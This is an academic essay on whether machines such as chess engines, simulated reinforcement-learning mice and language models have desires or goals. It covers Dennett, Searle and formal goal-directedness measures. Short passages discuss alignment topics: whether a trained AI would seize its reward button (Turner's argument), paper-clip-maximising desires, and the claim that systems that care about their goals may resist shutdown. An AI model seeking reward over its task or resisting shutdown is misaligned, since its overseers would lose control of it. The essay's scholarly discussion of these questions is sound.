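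They then argue that basic desires, the ones we have for no further reason, always give us reasons to act. Only feelings of attraction or aversion, or dispositions to have them, can give us reasons without needing reasons of their own, so every basic desire is a feeling or a disposition to feel. The disposition is enough even when the feeling is absent. Someone who hates tomatoes can have a good reason to leave them off her plate while she is deep in conversation and feeling nothing about them.

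This is one of the better arguments that desire needs feeling, but it supports the argument from desire less than one might expect. Smithies and Weiss say that feeling is not necessary for motivation. They think a creature with no emotional feelings could have states that move it just as ours move us, and they accept that such states explain some behaviour in unconscious creatures, but they don't call these states desires. A functionalist can instead say that radioman has a desire that gives him no reason, and Quinn himself was unsure which view was right.

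The standard theory also requires that an action make sense from the agent's own point of view, and the dispute matters more for this requirement. If Smithies and Weiss are right, an unfeeling machine could have states that cause it to act but nothing that justifies the action to the machine. Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, doubts this and suggests that emotional experiences may matter because of their function, not how they feel. If so, an unfelt state with the same function might also justify an action.

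### Weather Watchers and Vulcans

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are the reverse of radioman. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (Atheist Ethicist, 2018) quotes a passage from Strawson's *Mental Reality* that describes them as intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and "profoundly interested in the local weather". One of them may long for sunshine all week and be disappointed when it rains, without being disposed to do anything about it.

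Someone who defines desire as a disposition to act could reply that a Weather Watcher would bring about the sunshine if it could. Milligan objects in *Whimsical Desires* that this reply makes the theory too easy to defend, because one could say the same of anyone who desired anything. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees with Strawson that a disposition to act is not the core of wanting, but does not think Strawson has shown that pleasure is. The nearest real cases to the Weather Watchers are perhaps the brain-injured people who talk about their plans but never begin them, though unlike the Weather Watchers they can act when someone prompts them.

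The philosopher David Chalmers imagines creatures he calls Vulcans, which are conscious but feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They may still care about advancing science or helping others. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers uses them to argue that a being can matter morally without being able to enjoy or suffer anything, provided it is conscious. If Vulcans are possible, having goals does not require good or bad feelings, though it may still require consciousness.

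Human beings are probably not much like Vulcans. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers thinks that pleasure and displeasure affect nearly all our decisions, more than common sense recognises. But he also thinks that philosophers confuse emotional desires with goals. A Vulcan could have goals without emotional desires.

Smithies and Weiss would have to say that a Vulcan desires nothing. They could still say it has reasons to act, because they think that someone who sees another person suffering and feels nothing about it may have good grounds to believe that relieving the suffering is worthwhile. On their view, a Vulcan doctor might work all night to save a patient, and with excellent reason, without wanting the patient to live. Many people would give up the theory of desire before they accepted that description of the doctor.

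## A chess program that does not ask to play

A chess program, like a Vulcan, pursues a goal without good or bad feelings, and hardly anyone thinks the program is conscious. It can also choose between actions by working out where each would lead, which thermostats and bacteria cannot do.

### A two-move search

Suppose a program has two moves, A and B, and its opponent has two replies to each. The program scores the resulting positions by counting pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a rook worth 5.

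| Program's move | Result of the opponent's reply | Value | Value with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Program loses a rook | −5 | +5 |
| A | Program loses a pawn | −1 | +1 |
| B | Neither side loses anything | 0 | 0 |
| B | Program wins a pawn | +1 | −1 |

The program gives each move the lowest value among the opponent's possible replies, which amounts to assuming that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. It then plays the move with the highest value. Here A is worth −5 and B is worth 0, so it plays B. Programmers call this rule minimax.

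Real programs apply the rule to much bigger trees. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1,200 ways to play one move and a reply, and about 1.5 million ways to play two of each. A program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and estimates how good each position is. It can also skip much of the tree. Once it has calculated that B guarantees at least 0, it can reject A as soon as it finds the reply that wins the opponent a rook, without examining the other reply.

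If we reverse the sign of every value and run the same search, the worst result of A becomes +1 and the worst result of B becomes −1, so the program plays A. It is now working toward losing its own pieces, and it assumes that its opponent will try to prevent this. Only the goal has changed, and we can explain both choices without mentioning a feeling. Hume thought that reasoning needs a passion to give it direction, and in this program the numerical values fill that role.

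### How AlphaZero gets its numbers

A person chose the piece values in this example. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learns its own. It starts with the rules of chess and a neural network with random settings, and plays millions of games against itself. The network estimates the likely result of any position, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and rates which moves are worth examining. The search follows the promising lines further and averages the estimates it finds there, instead of assuming the reply that is worst for the program. Training then adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to how the games ended and its move ratings closer to those the search produced.

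By the direction-of-fit test, the estimates seem more like beliefs than desires, because training corrects them to match the facts. AlphaZero's goal also depends on wins counting as +1 and on the program favoring moves with higher estimates. If an engineer kept the estimates but made the program favor moves with lower ones, it would use the same knowledge of chess to try to lose.

### Dennett's three stances

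Someone playing against AlphaZero can't run its search in her head, but she can still predict some of its moves. If she leaves her queen undefended, it will probably take it. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used a chess computer to distinguish three ways of making such predictions:

- The physical stance uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In practice people mostly use it for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the computer isn't plugged in.
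- The design stance assumes that the machine works as its designers intended. Anyone who follows the two-move search step by step is using it.
- The intentional stance assumes that the machine is rational, and works out what it ought to do given its goals and its information.

By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance. That left the intentional stance, in which a player assumes the program will make the most rational move. This is risky because a flawed program won't always do so. Dennett remarked that a player who dislikes attributing goals to a machine can refuse to, and accept losing to it.

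On Dennett's view, the two-move table does not explain the desire away, even though it shows that the program only compares numbers. An opponent can use the intentional stance, a programmer the design stance and a repairman the physical stance for the same machine without contradicting one another. Dennett thought that intentional explanations are always incomplete, because they assume that the system is rational, and somebody eventually has to explain that rationality by describing a mechanism. For the two-move program, the table gives that explanation in full. If neuroscientists ever did the same for a human chess player, few people would conclude that she had never wanted to win.

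### Why Dennett denied that this is pretence

In 1971, Dennett thought it was misplaced to ask whether a chess computer *really* has desires. His definition required only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer help explain and predict what it does, and he thought that talking about its "goal-specifications" instead would give the same predictions. Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, reprinted in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, and argued that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

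This seems to make having a desire depend on the observer. An engineer who understands a thermostat completely has no need to say it wants anything, and a clever enough observer might not need to say that we do either. Dennett credited this objection to the philosopher Robert Nozick and responded by imagining Martians who can predict all human movements from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone and correctly predict each movement of his fingers. But unless they see that countless other finger movements would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. Dennett concluded that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it works is an objective matter.

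Likewise, AlphaZero would take the undefended queen with a bishop or a knight, on this computer or another, and a list of voltages would not show that.

Dennett had a good answer to the charge of pretence, but it required him to apply the stance very broadly. He applied it to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about blossoming, and even to lightning, and he declined to separate real believers from things we merely find it useful to treat as believers. He excluded the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew that it would stay where it was, so the description adds no predictive power.

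### Searle on real and "as-if" intentionality

The American philosopher John Searle thought Dennett had refused to make the distinction that matters, between real and "as-if" intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something, and both beliefs and desires have it. A person who has gone all day without water is thirsty. People also call a dry lawn thirsty, but they only mean that it behaves in some ways as if it were. If as-if intentionality were enough for having a mind, Searle argued, water running downhill would have one too, since it behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom.

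Dennett's lectern example deals with most of this, because we can predict where the water will go without crediting it with any aims, but it doesn't cover the chess program. There the stance helps us predict the program's moves, and Searle would still say "as if". His best-known argument, in *Minds Brains Programs*, suggests why. He imagined himself locked in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that his answers look like a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. In a chess version, a clerk receives the numbers from the two-move table without being told that they concern chess. Her instructions are to find the lower number in each pair and then pick the pair where that number is higher. She will choose B every time without wanting to save a rook.

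In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, the American philosopher John Haugeland replied that Searle was right about the man in the room but had missed the point. Nobody had suggested that the processor would understand Chinese. The hope was that the whole system would, of which the processor is only one part. Likewise, the clerk's indifference to the rook is little evidence of whether the whole system has a goal, just as a single neuron in a chess player's brain presumably doesn't want to win.

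In his 1987 book, Dennett gave another reply, about where intentionality comes from. Suppose a woman wants to hibernate until the 25th century and builds a robot to carry her capsule, find energy and avoid danger. The robot will have to make plans she never foresaw, but its purposes come from hers, so on the usual view its intentionality is borrowed. Dennett pointed out that natural selection built us, in much the same sense, to carry our genes into the future. Our purposes would then be borrowed too, as a dog's appetites would be on Hill's view.

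The robot's builder has purposes to pass on and evolution has none, but this difference makes it harder to see why having a purposeful designer should disqualify a system from having goals, since a blind process can give them to us. The reply is weaker against Searle's thirsty person, because her thirst differs from the lawn's in being felt as well as in its origin. If the feeling is what makes her desire real, Searle is using "desire" to mean felt desire, and everyone can agree that the chess program has no felt desires.

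### Haugeland on caring

Haugeland, however, wrote in a 1979 paper, "Understanding Natural Language", that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn" (quoted in Topos Institute, 2025). According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, he argued that some things people say make sense only to someone who knows what it is to feel ashamed or embarrassed. Knowing that requires a sense of oneself as something that experience can diminish or enlarge, which he thought computers lack.

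Haugeland's argument was about understanding language, and *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) disputes it even there. The paper argues that he had not shown that a system must simulate our emotional involvement to understand it, and that a system could simulate the involvement without having it. The argument is even weaker for chess, because a program can calculate that A loses a rook without being capable of embarrassment.

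By 2006 Haugeland was explaining "giving a damn" more in terms of responsibility. In the interview with Pagondiotis, he said a scientist has to care when theory and observation conflict. Usually she tries to resolve the conflict, but sometimes she has to face giving up the whole theory. He thought people can distinguish what someone tells them to do from what they ought to do, and can refuse. A computer can't refuse to execute whichever program has the highest priority.

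A chess program clearly fails this test because it cannot decide that chess is not worth playing. But a dog probably fails it too, and a dog looking for its dinner seems to want food. Haugeland described the kind of responsibility this test requires as the deepest essence of humanity, so it would be surprising if every agent had to have it.

If someone had objected in 1971 that a chess computer does not care about anything, Dennett would have replied that the intentional stance works regardless of what a system is made of or whether it is conscious. He had also never claimed that a chess computer was a complete model of a mind. He called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because, unlike any person or animal, it is only a machine for playing chess.

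### The overturned board

AlphaZero's pursuit of winning is narrow, which is obvious when no game is going on. It never looks for an opponent. If someone overturns the board when it is one move from checkmate, it does nothing. If someone swaps two pieces and enters the new position, it searches from there as readily as before. A person who wanted to win would surely object, which may suggest that the program never wanted to win at all.

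A chess program's failure to look for opponents is fairly weak evidence that it lacks desire. A guest at a party may have no interest in quizzes and never suggest one, but once her host persuades her to join a team, she may want very much to win. The program's lack of response to an overturned board is better evidence, because the guest would complain if her host tore up the answer sheets while her team was ahead. Her desire extends to what happens to the quiz in the room, but the program has no information about the room. It searches only legal chess moves, which don't include picking the pieces up off the floor.

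Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, conclude that AlphaZero has a narrower desire than people suppose. They adopt the version of the dispositional theory of desire that includes beliefs, along with Dennett's predictive test. On their account, AlphaZero desires to arrange the pieces into a winning position, but not to win chess matches. If it desired to win matches and had adequate beliefs about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

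It seems right to say that the program wants winning positions, and Dennett's own test recommends this. If it wanted to win matches, we would expect it to protest when the board is knocked over, and it doesn't. Wanting only winning positions fits its silence as well as its moves. That narrower goal still lets us predict that AlphaZero will take the queen, and that it will steer toward checkmate from a great many positions whatever its opponent tries. The goal would be empty only if we kept narrowing it after each failed prediction, until we were back with the lectern that wants to stay put. AlphaZero shows much the kind of plasticity and persistence that Nagel looked for, but only within the game.

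Jebari and Lundborg call a desire more productive if it can direct behaviour in a wider variety of situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it yields a desire to eat the salad. A desire to make as many paper clips as possible would be very productive, since it could give a machine reasons to do almost anything, including play chess if that led to more paper clips. A desire for a winning position in chess can yield a desire to move a particular pawn, but never a desire to make paper clips.

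They also argue that an unproductive desire can't produce a more productive one. The world can confirm or correct a belief, but in their view only existing desires can reinforce a desire. So a chess program will not become a general agent just by getting better at chess. They accept that programmers or natural selection could give a machine broader desires. That is a large exception, because researchers can train a program on new tasks whenever they like, and some think that success at long tasks in an unpredictable world requires something like wanting.

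### Teaching it to ask for a game

Programmers could make the machine *appear* to want a game. O'Reilly's *AI's desire* suggests connecting AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier program for the board game Go, to a smart speaker and a camera so that it could invite passers-by to play, even by name. O'Reilly can easily imagine this, but not what it would mean for the computer to want the game.

Whether a chess program that invites people to play has a goal of winning games depends on how its programmers connect the parts. They might write a separate script that issues an invitation whenever the camera detects a face. The machine would then keep inviting people even if nobody ever accepted, and the invitations would have nothing to do with winning. Alternatively, they could add "invite someone" to the actions that the search considers, give the program a way to predict who will accept, and score it by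 games won over a month. It would then invite the people most likely to play, change its approach when they refused, and perhaps favour weak opponents. There would be good reason to say that this program had a goal of winning games, but no reason to think that it enjoyed them.

### Thin goals and volunteer clubs

Many people will feel that even this improved machine doesn't care, and late in his life Dennett came to have some sympathy with them. According to the conference abstract *Desire homuncularism*, he suggested in 2017 that genuine minds need a different architecture from the one he had previously imagined, with parts that have simpler forms of caring and agency of their own. *Desire homuncularism* develops this into the thesis that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler ones.

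It illustrates the thesis by comparing a stereotypical corporation with a volunteer club. The corporation still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but the club's aims shift when it gains or loses members, because they come from what the members want. The club is also harder to fool. False figures in a spreadsheet might convince the corporation that it had made a profit, but fooling the club would require fooling every member about what they care about.

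AlphaGo is like the corporation. It has a complicated model of the game, but its goal is "thin", meaning that little connects the goal to anything in the world. Dennett made a similar point about a simple thermostat, whose controls could just as well regulate the water in a tank. In the two-move program, reversing the signs reversed the goal, and no other part of the program counteracted the change or was affected by it. It would be much harder to make a dog avoid food and seek injury by altering one thing about it.

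This plausibly explains why the caring seems thin, but the thinness may matter less than *Desire homuncularism* suggests. The paper says that a system indifferent to its goals is more like a tool and probably easier to shut down, while one that really cares is more likely to fight for them. Yet corporations, its own example of centralised goals, fight quite hard for their profits. People, whose desires are distributed, are also fairly easy to fool, as the effect of addiction on the dopamine system shows.

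It is also unclear what counts as a part that cares. Many chess programs add up separate scores for material, king safety and pawn arrangement. If a programmer removes one of these, the program starts to aim at different positions, just as the club's aims shift when a member leaves. Nobody would say that such a program cares about chess more than AlphaGo does. The defender has to deny that a score for king safety is a simple desire, and then explain what is. *Desire homuncularism* takes its explanation from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who finds the simplest form of purpose in pairs of physical processes that each help to keep the other going. Such processes need not be biological, so a machine could in principle have them. But this again makes caring depend on self-maintenance, and it faces the same objection as the argument about the bacterium.

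## A simulated mouse and three tests for goals

According to Dennett's intentional stance, we can say that a chess program has a goal if saying so helps us predict its moves. Dennett gave no way to calculate how much it helps. Three papers, each with at least one author from the AI company DeepMind, have since turned his idea into mathematics. Two use the example of a mouse looking for cheese, and a very simple version of it can illustrate all three.

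The mouse is a few lines of code. It starts each trial in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese in the square to its left or its right. It moves left or right, and the trial ends.

### Comparing a goal with a fixed rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of a system. As a device, it follows some rule that takes it from inputs to outputs. As an agent, it picks whatever action best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Each description gives the observed behaviour a certain probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the system is an agent. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, the formula is:

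P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose the mouse can smell which side the cheese is on. An experimenter places the cheese on a random side in each of ten trials, and the mouse reaches it every time. The goal hypothesis gives each success a probability of 0.9, to allow for mistakes. The device hypothesis gives each success a probability of 0.5, because it covers only rules that ignore the cheese. The probability of ten successes is 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.35) under the goal hypothesis and 0.5¹⁰ (about 0.001) under the device hypothesis. The formula gives a probability of 0.997 that the mouse is pursuing the cheese. With eight successes and two failures it would be 0.82, and with seven successes only 0.33.

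These numbers depend heavily on which rules we allow the device to follow. "Turn toward the stronger smell" is also a fixed rule, and it predicts ten successes as well as the goal does. If the device hypothesis consisted of that rule alone, with the same allowance for mistakes, the probability would stay at 0.5 however many trials we ran. Orseau and colleagues say the thermostat has this problem, because "start heating if it's cold" is about as simple a description as "keep the room near the set temperature".

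They contrast the thermostat with AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that can choose moves without searching ahead. The network only reacts to the board, but describing it as a device would take an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers. It is much simpler to say that it wants to win at Go.

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a walled grid that contained four coloured balloons. The agent description allowed four goals, one for each balloon. The device description covered rules that set the next move based on the last move and the contents of the square in front. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules, even excluding those with randomness. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. The odds still favoured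 an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because that balloon was so hard to reach.

One weakness of this method is that it considers only what a system actually does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock's behaviour would perfectly fit the hypothesis that it wants to stop the water.

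### Changing what a choice leads to

The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does.

Their mouse cannot smell the cheese, and it has to cross ice. With probability *p* = 0.75 it ends up in the square it chose, and otherwise it slides into the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

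*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. A mouse that learns from experience will therefore come to choose right. A mouse with the fixed rule "turn right" makes the same choice, so once the first mouse has learned this, we can't tell them apart from their choices.

Now the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left, so that *q* = 0.1, and retrains both mice. The learning mouse switches to turning left and gets the cheese 70 percent of the time, while the other still turns right and gets it only 30 percent of the time. The experimenter could instead leave the cheese mostly on the right and make the ice so slippery that *p* = 0.25. Turning left would again be best, because the mouse would usually slide to the right.

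Let *π*(*q*) be the policy that the mouse settles on for a given value of *q*. Simplified to this case, Kenton and colleagues count the mouse's choice as a decision aimed at the cheese if it meets two conditions:

1. *π*(0.9) ≠ *π*(0.1), so moving the cheese changes the policy.
2. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, then *π*(0.9) = *π*(0.1).

The second condition rules out a mouse that responds to the cheese for an irrelevant reason, such as a floor that tilts under the cheese's weight. A similar experiment separates ends from means. A mouse that is after the cheese stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, which shows that it was adapting only as a means of getting the cheese.

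The thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaced the heater with a machine that cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat passes if we include the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems that learn by reward. The policy no longer adapts once engineers stop training it, so the training process is an agent but the trained policy usually is not. Schroeder's theory, which ties desire to learning, has a similar consequence.

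Kenton and colleagues stress that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This seems right for the thermostat but is harder to accept for a bacterium. If a chemical that *E. coli* swims toward became poisonous, an individual cell would presumably keep swimming toward it, and only natural selection would change the response. By this test, the agent would be the lineage rather than the bacterium, which is not what most people mean by "agent".

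The result also depends on how we describe the system. In one example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer and somebody builds it. The test identifies the blueprint as the decision if the model includes it, and the thermometer itself if the model leaves the blueprint out. The procedure also assumes that agents always respond optimally to changes, and it can mistake a person and a robot with the same goal for a single agent.

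### Scoring how well a goal predicts

The first two tests classify a system as an agent or a non-agent, although Orseau and colleagues attach a probability to their answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead calculate how goal-directed a policy is. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how well we can predict the policy by supposing that it optimises a given utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

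Suppose that the mouse can smell the cheese again, that there is no ice, and that it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. To avoid assuming that a cheese-seeking mouse never makes mistakes, MacDermott and colleagues consider a whole range of policies, each as random as possible for its rate of success:

P(toward the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

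When β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and as β increases it approaches the cheese more and more reliably. The best fit to this mouse is β = ln 2, which gives exactly 0.8. The MEG score measures how much better the best-fitting policy predicts the mouse than a random guess does. For a single choice among *n* options, it is:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of ln P(choice) − ln(1/*n*)

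For this mouse, the average of ln P(choice) is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and ln(1/2) = −0.69, so its score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because β can be negative and its behavior is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

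Reaching a difficult goal is stronger evidence of goal-directedness than reaching an easy one, because fewer policies would succeed. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid of forty squares, where a simulated agent had to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to two, the best policy's goal-directedness score fell from 37.8 to 21.4.

For the same reason, a low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal, since the researchers may have measured the wrong outcomes. The score also depends on the situations a policy gets into, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if their first moves differ and they then spend their time in different parts of the grid.

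The table shows the results of the three tests for mice that can smell the cheese. The assumptions are the same as in the worked examples, and the cheese is on each side in five of the ten trials.

| Mouse | Probability of being an agent (Orseau and colleagues) | Would its policy adapt? (Kenton and colleagues) | MEG toward cheese (MacDermott and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese and is still learning | 0.997 | Yes | 0.69 |
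| Always reaches the cheese but has stopped learning | 0.997 | No | 0.69 |
| Always turns right | 0.006 | No | 0 |

The tests give different results for the mouse that has stopped learning. It is probably best to say that the mouse has a goal but can't learn a new way to reach it, since a person who has stopped learning may still want her dinner. The inability to learn is still a real limitation, because the mouse would run away from the cheese every time if the experimenter reversed its controls.

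### Does everything maximise something?

A common objection to tests like these is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can always write one that gives 1 for doing exactly what the system does and 0 for anything else. The mouse that always turns right would then be maximising right turns, and a rock would be maximising its stillness, much as Dennett's lectern supposedly wanted to stay put. If a goal is just a function that a system maximises, then everything has a goal, and it is pointless to say that a particular system has one.

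This is a good objection to that definition of a goal, but each of the tests requires something more.

Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to complicated goals. In one version, each extra bit in a goal's description halves its starting weight. "Reach the cheese" is short, but a goal that lists every turn the mouse made is long, so it starts with a tiny weight. It also predicts no better than a device rule containing the same list. Device rules need weights too, and some weightings penalise them so heavily that nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues propose a heavier penalty on goals to compensate, so the answer in borderline cases will depend on the penalties we choose.

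Kenton and colleagues require the policy to depend on what the action brings about. The mouse with the fixed rule fails this test because it turns right no matter where this leads. A mouse that loved turning right for its own sake might behave the same way, but people who love an activity for its own sake usually respond to something about it. A woman who loves dancing will probably stop if it begins to hurt, while nothing will make the fixed-rule mouse turn left.

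MacDermott and colleagues accept that a policy with no randomness gets the maximum score when measured against its own actions. Their solution is to leave those actions out of the utility function. The mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 for right turns, but 0 for cheese if the cheese is equally often on either side. Similarly, measuring a language model against the text it produces would reveal very little about its goal-directedness.

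The objection is still right that somebody has to choose which goals or outcomes to consider. But once we have chosen, the claim that a system is pursuing cheese can be false, as it is for the mouse that always turns right.

### How the mouse learns

Some of these mice learn, usually through reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after some of them, and adjusts its policy so that it tends to get more reward in future.

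Suppose the program stores a single number, *θ*, and the mouse turns toward the smell of cheese with probability 1/(1 + e^−*θ*). At first *θ* is 0, so this probability is 0.5. Whenever the mouse gets the cheese, the program gives a reward of 1 and increases *θ* by:

step size × reward × (1 − probability of the turn it took)

With a step size of 1, the first reward raises *θ* to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. The second raises *θ* to 0.88 and the probability to 0.71. When the mouse turns away from the smell, it gets no reward and *θ* stays the same. After a few hundred trials, the mouse will nearly always go to the cheese. This is a simple example of a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly instead of learning to predict the results of actions.

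### Is the mouse after the reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes a policy and isn't, in general, what the policy seeks. Turner thinks it is usually a mistake to say that a system like the mouse wants the reward. The description is natural, though, and an introductory textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning how to act so as "to maximize a numerical reward signal".

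The mouse's program uses the reward only to adjust *θ*. When the mouse chooses a turn, the program uses *θ* and the smell, so the mouse would still run to the cheese if a programmer removed the reward after training.

Turner calls something a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He imagines a person who trains an AI to put away trash, pressing a reward button each time it does. Each press strengthens whatever led the AI to put the trash away. The AI may later work out that the button affects its training, but training has so far strengthened its tendency to put away trash, not to press buttons. Turner therefore sees no reason to expect it to seize the button to get reward.

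Training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it need not produce policies that seek reward. He compares it to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures devoted to maximising it. He also points out that selecting for reward means selecting for anything that always comes with it. If the mouse gets a reward only when it reaches the cheese, and the cheese is the only yellow object around, training favours reaching the cheese and reaching yellow objects just as strongly as getting reward.

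This is a problem for the three tests, because ten successful trials fit all three goals equally well. To find out which goal the mouse has, the experimenter would have to separate them, for example by putting white cheese on one side and yellow wax on the other. MacDermott and colleagues say their measure can't yet distinguish true goals from ones that coincide with them in familiar situations, and suggest that experiments like Kenton's may help.

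Turner acknowledges some limits to his argument. In 2023 he added a note saying the essay is about policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. He accepts that AIXI, an idealised theoretical agent, maximises reward, and that an algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy would too. But he thinks the conditions for such guarantees don't hold in the real world, where a machine that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He also says he had not analysed reinforcement learning applied to a language model that has already learned from text.

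According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A mouse that predicted the reward from each turn and chose the turn with the higher prediction would be closer to seeking reward, because its choice would depend on those predictions.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating the training process and the trained policy as one thing. If the experimenter moves the reward to the side without cheese and leaves learning on, *θ* will gradually fall until the mouse follows the reward. If the experimenter switches learning off first, the mouse will keep following the cheese. So it seems that the training process pursues reward, in Kenton's sense, while the trained mouse pursues cheese or something that usually comes with it.

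### Butlin on learning and agency

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that learning from reward can be relevant to agency even if the trained mouse doesn't want the reward. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he defends researchers' practice of calling reinforcement learning systems "agents" but not systems trained by supervised learning. In supervised learning, a program adjusts itself to match correct answers, such as the labels on a set of photographs.

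Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs for particular inputs. This is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria, so Butlin needs another way to tell them apart. He argues that reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning their value as a means to something else. It produces systems that use the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a series of interactions. A supervised system, Butlin says, learns only to give better outputs for individual inputs.

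Suppose a wall stands between the mouse and the cheese, so the mouse has to move away from the cheese to get around it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen that first step because it helps the mouse reach the cheese later. A program that learned to label photographs "cheese on the left" or "cheese on the right" would have no such step to learn, because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it sees next. The mouse that makes only one turn per trial is a poor example of an agent by this standard, because the trial ends before its action can affect what it smells next.

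Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a similar standard for agency itself, defining it as the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. This definition allows for artificial agents but would exclude our mouse, which stores only *θ* and has no model of where each turn leads. Kenton's definition is more lenient because it requires that the mouse's policy would change if its actions had different effects, but not that the mouse represent those effects.

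### What the tests leave out

None of these tests measures sentience. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton's definition and calls the result functional rather than phenomenal agency, where "phenomenal" refers to experience. Two mice that made the same choices in every situation would get the same result on every test, even if one enjoyed the cheese and the other felt nothing.

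Goal-directed behaviour might still be indirect evidence of feeling. A real mouse that works hard for cheese probably enjoys it. We think so partly because its brain resembles ours and we know that we enjoy food. We have no similar reason to think the simulated mouse enjoys anything, because its whole policy is one number and a formula.

A low score is not evidence that a system feels nothing, either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's MEG score is zero for any utility function it cannot affect. Strawson's Weather Watchers, who cannot affect the weather, would therefore score zero for sunshine even if they longed for it. The tests would also have little behavior to measure in a patient with auto-activation deficit who sat still all day.

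If the simulated mouse feels nothing, as nearly everyone would agree, then a system can be goal-directed by these tests without being sentient. Like the thermostat, the mouse counts against the claim that anything with functional desires must have feelings. Smithies and Weiss could still accept all the calculations but deny that the mouse has desires in their sense.

The tests also don't show that the goal is the mouse's own. If the programmer had rewarded the mouse for missing the cheese, it would have learned to run away every time, and its MEG score would still have been 0.69.

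## A language model answering once and running in a loop

The simulated mouse stored its whole policy as one number. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, stores billions of numbers, adjusted in training to predict text well. By itself it does even less than the mouse, because it only returns predictions and can't move anything. But people now build systems around these models that work on a task for hours, and some start work without anyone asking.

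### One call at a time

A language model is a mathematical function. Its input is a piece of text, and its output is a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Suppose the text is "The backup has", and only three words could follow. The model gives "finished" a score of 2, "failed" a score of 1 and "started" a score of 0. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

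P(word) = e^(score/*T*) / (the sum of e^(score/*T*) over all the words)

*T* is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.2, "finished" has a probability of 0.993, so the model will nearly always continue the text the same way.

Ordinary software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and calls the function again. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 calls. Even a model that answers a single question therefore runs in a loop, though the loop changes only the text. It allows a little feedback, since a model that reasons step by step can produce a wrong sum and correct it a few lines later.

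Once the answer is complete, the model does nothing. Its numbers stay in the computer's memory, and the conversation stays in a file. A separate program, not the model, waits for the next question.

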